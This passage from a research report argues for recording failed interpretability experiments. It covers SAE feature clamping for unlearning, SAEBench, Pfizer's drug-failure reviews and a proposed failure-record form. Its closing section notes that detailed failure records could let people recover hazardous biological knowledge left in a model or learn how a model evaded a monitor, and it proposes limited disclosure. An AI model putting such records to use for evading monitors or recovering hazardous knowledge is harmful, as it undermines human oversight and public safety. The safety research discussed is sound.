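*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a short two-stage template for machine learning. Researchers register their question, data, measures and baselines before training any model, then register again before using the test data. This limits choices that can greatly change a result. In one earlier study of social media, for example, a model could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would be shared at least ten times, but it explained only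 about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers try the template and concluded that several might have reported biased results without it. This was a small interview study, so it can't show how large the benefit would be.

The two stages would suit interventions well. A team could register its claim and the smallest useful effect before looking for a feature, then register the chosen feature, layer and strengths before running the final test. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that reviewers could also find flaws before a team spends its computing budget. But Karl and colleagues report that preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, despite a NeurIPS workshop devoted to it. They think this is partly because the field moves quickly and researchers need flexibility.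 Preregistration also can't capture failures from exploratory work, which has no plan to register.

### A shared platform

Lan and colleagues want a permanent place for work that falls outside papers, including critiques, replications, partial results and failures. Their proposed platform would combine code repositories with forums, and researchers could comment on a single graph or assumption at any time. Contributors would build a public portfolio of reviews and small results, much as programmers do on GitHub. Readers could avoid spam by filtering by votes or viewing only comments from verified experts.

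For failed interventions, the most useful part of the platform is a map of which claims depend on which others. If someone showed that a widely used SAE was faulty, the platform could warn everyone following a claim that relied on it. The map would also help readers see when several failures share a cause.

Lan and colleagues motivate the idea with two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a small network. A third paper later found both partly right, but not comparable because their methods differed. The platform might have exposed the mismatch sooner, but it has no users yet, so this is speculation. Voting could bury unpopular results, and a map of claims takes work to maintain. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on active participation.

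### Turning a failure into a benchmark

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the biology unlearning experiment by Farrell and colleagues into one of eight standard tests for SAEs, with help from all three of the original researchers. For each SAE, the test tries various numbers of features and clamp strengths. To limit the side effects that spoiled the original result, it keeps only the settings that leave accuracy on unrelated questions above 99%, then reports the lowest accuracy on hazardous questions among those settings.

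Karvonen's team also added two tests that set features to zero. They reasoned that strongly pushing a few features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many more. Zeroing removes a concept only if the researchers have found all the features that represent it.

This is the clearest case of a failure that still influences later work. The team applied the benchmark to more than 200 SAEs, and other researchers have used the unlearning test since, including in *AbsTopK* (2025). *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a new training step improved some scores but lowered the unlearning scores of one family of SAEs. Without the test, the researchers might not have noticed the drop.

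A benchmark records only part of what a failure showed. The unlearning score compares SAEs only with one another, so a rising score doesn't show that they now work as well as fine-tuning. The benchmark also omits the original control with random directions, and it covers only one set of hazardous questions because the model performed too poorly on most of the others to test unlearning on them.

Publishing the failure also prompted another team to try again. Five months later, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* presented two new clamping procedures. One scored 0.823 on the paper's own combined measure of forgetting and retention, slightly above the 0.807 for the fine-tuning method RMU. But it kept only 88% of the model's above-chance accuracy on general questions, while RMU kept all of it. Its higher score therefore came from removing more harmful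 knowledge.

### What drug companies learned

More than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials never win approval, according to research cited by Sungmin Lee, so drug companies have good reason to study their failures. In 2012, Paul Morgan and colleagues at Pfizer reviewed 44 of the company's projects that had reached mid-stage trials. They asked whether each drug had reached the right part of the body, bound to its target and had the expected biological effect there, which they called the three pillars of survival. In 43% of cases, they could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the idea behind the drug. AstraZeneca introduced a similar framework with five criteria: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. In 2018, it reported that the share of its candidates that successfully completed late-stage trials had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to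 19% in 2012–2016.

Pfizer's questions apply well to a clamp, since researchers can ask whether the change reached the model, whether it altered the intended feature and whether later layers responded. But AstraZeneca's figures compare two periods at one company, so other changes in those years may explain some of the improvement. A drug's target is also a known molecule, whereas an SAE feature may not correspond to anything the model uses. Drug trials are so expensive that classifying a failure adds almost nothing to the cost, but a clamp may take an afternoon, and recording its failure could take longer than the experiment. However, activations in a model are much easier to measure than a drug's effects in a patient.

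### A one-page failure record

The form below is original to this report, and no research group has tested it. The right-hand column applies it to Basu and colleagues' attempt to correct missed medical hazards by clamping SAE features.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | One sentence that could be false | Twenty SAE features linked to hazards influence whether the model flags a hazard |
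| Prediction | Direction and smallest useful effect, with the date | Clamping the features to their average level in caught cases corrects missed hazards |
| Model and tools | Exact versions and settings | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct; SAE with 16,384 entries, trained for the study on layer 14; sampling method for this experiment not stated |
| Evidence of delivery | Measured change inside the model | None reported |
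| Controls | Random, positive and baseline | Random features: 0 of 79 misses corrected; no positive control reported |
| Result | Count or effect, with an interval | 0 of 79 misses corrected (95% interval 0 to 4.6%); 0 of 65 correct detections lost (0 to 5.6%) |
| Rival explanations | Most likely first | The clamp never reached the model; its values were too low; the SAE was poor; later layers compensated; the features have no influence |
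| Beliefs | Probability before and after | Features influence the answer: 0.50 to 0.48. Clamp made a large enough change: 0.40 to 0.07 |
| What would reopen it | A specific result or check | Compare layer-14 activations with and without the clamp, then rerun with a clamp that demonstrably changes them |

The example uses illustrative probabilities for seeing no change in any of the 144 verdicts. If the clamp worked, the assumed probability is 0.02 if the features matter and 0.10 if they don't. The second figure is low because passing activations through an imperfect SAE should change a few verdicts anyway. If the clamp didn't work, the assumed probability is 0.50 whether or not the features matter. Readers who disagree can put in their own numbers.

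The record shows that the failure provides almost no evidence about the SAE features, although a one-line summary such as "clamping SAE features corrected no errors" would make it sound like evidence against them.

### Objections

Busy researchers may never fill in the form. Sungmin Lee, who argues for publishing failures, admits that "a failure publication system that no one uses solves nothing". Software could fill in the versions, controls and intervals from the experiment's logs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that AI systems that run experiments can keep every attempt, including failures. People would still have to write the claim, the rival explanations and the conditions for reopening, but a team could do this only for cases where it had made a definite prediction.

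Recording failures may be more worthwhile now that AI systems also read the literature. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that a record with few failures gives these systems little practice at recognizing false hypotheses. This is plausible but largely untested. Sungmin Lee has proposed an experiment in which language models predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials with and without records of related failures, but has not run it.

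Lee also warns that publishing many careless entries could be worse than publishing none. Lee would sort failures into flawed experiments, sound experiments with a null result, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. The clamp in the example belongs in the last group. Readers could search only for records with confirmed delivery and a successful positive control, which would exclude most of the uninformative entries. Automated checks would also help. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that reruns interpretability research done by AI agents. The system often found code that failed to run, and in one case it got a score of 0.72 where the original work had reported 0.66. Such a system can catch errors like these more easily than it can catch a badly chosen hypothesis.

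Another danger is that readers will draw too broad a conclusion from a recorded failure. In one experiment by Farrell and colleagues, setting a feature to zero did not remove the answer, but that was far from showing that SAEs can't be used for unlearning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends labelling inconclusive results as inconclusive and stating what further measurement would resolve them. Corrections must also reach people who have already read the original. *Dead Science Walking* notes that retracted papers often continue to be cited favourably. A failure record should therefore include its current status and links to later attempts.

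Some failures are risky to publish in full. If an unlearning method leaves knowledge about biological weapons in a model, people could use a detailed record to recover it. They could also misuse a record of how a model evaded a monitor. A research team could publish the claim, the method and the failure rate, and give the prompts and feature numbers only to the model's developer and trusted researchers. Software security researchers often do something similar, withholding details of a flaw until the maker has had time to fix it. This works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall copies already in use. The team may then have to keep the recovery method private indefinitely, but it can still disclose that the unlearning failed.
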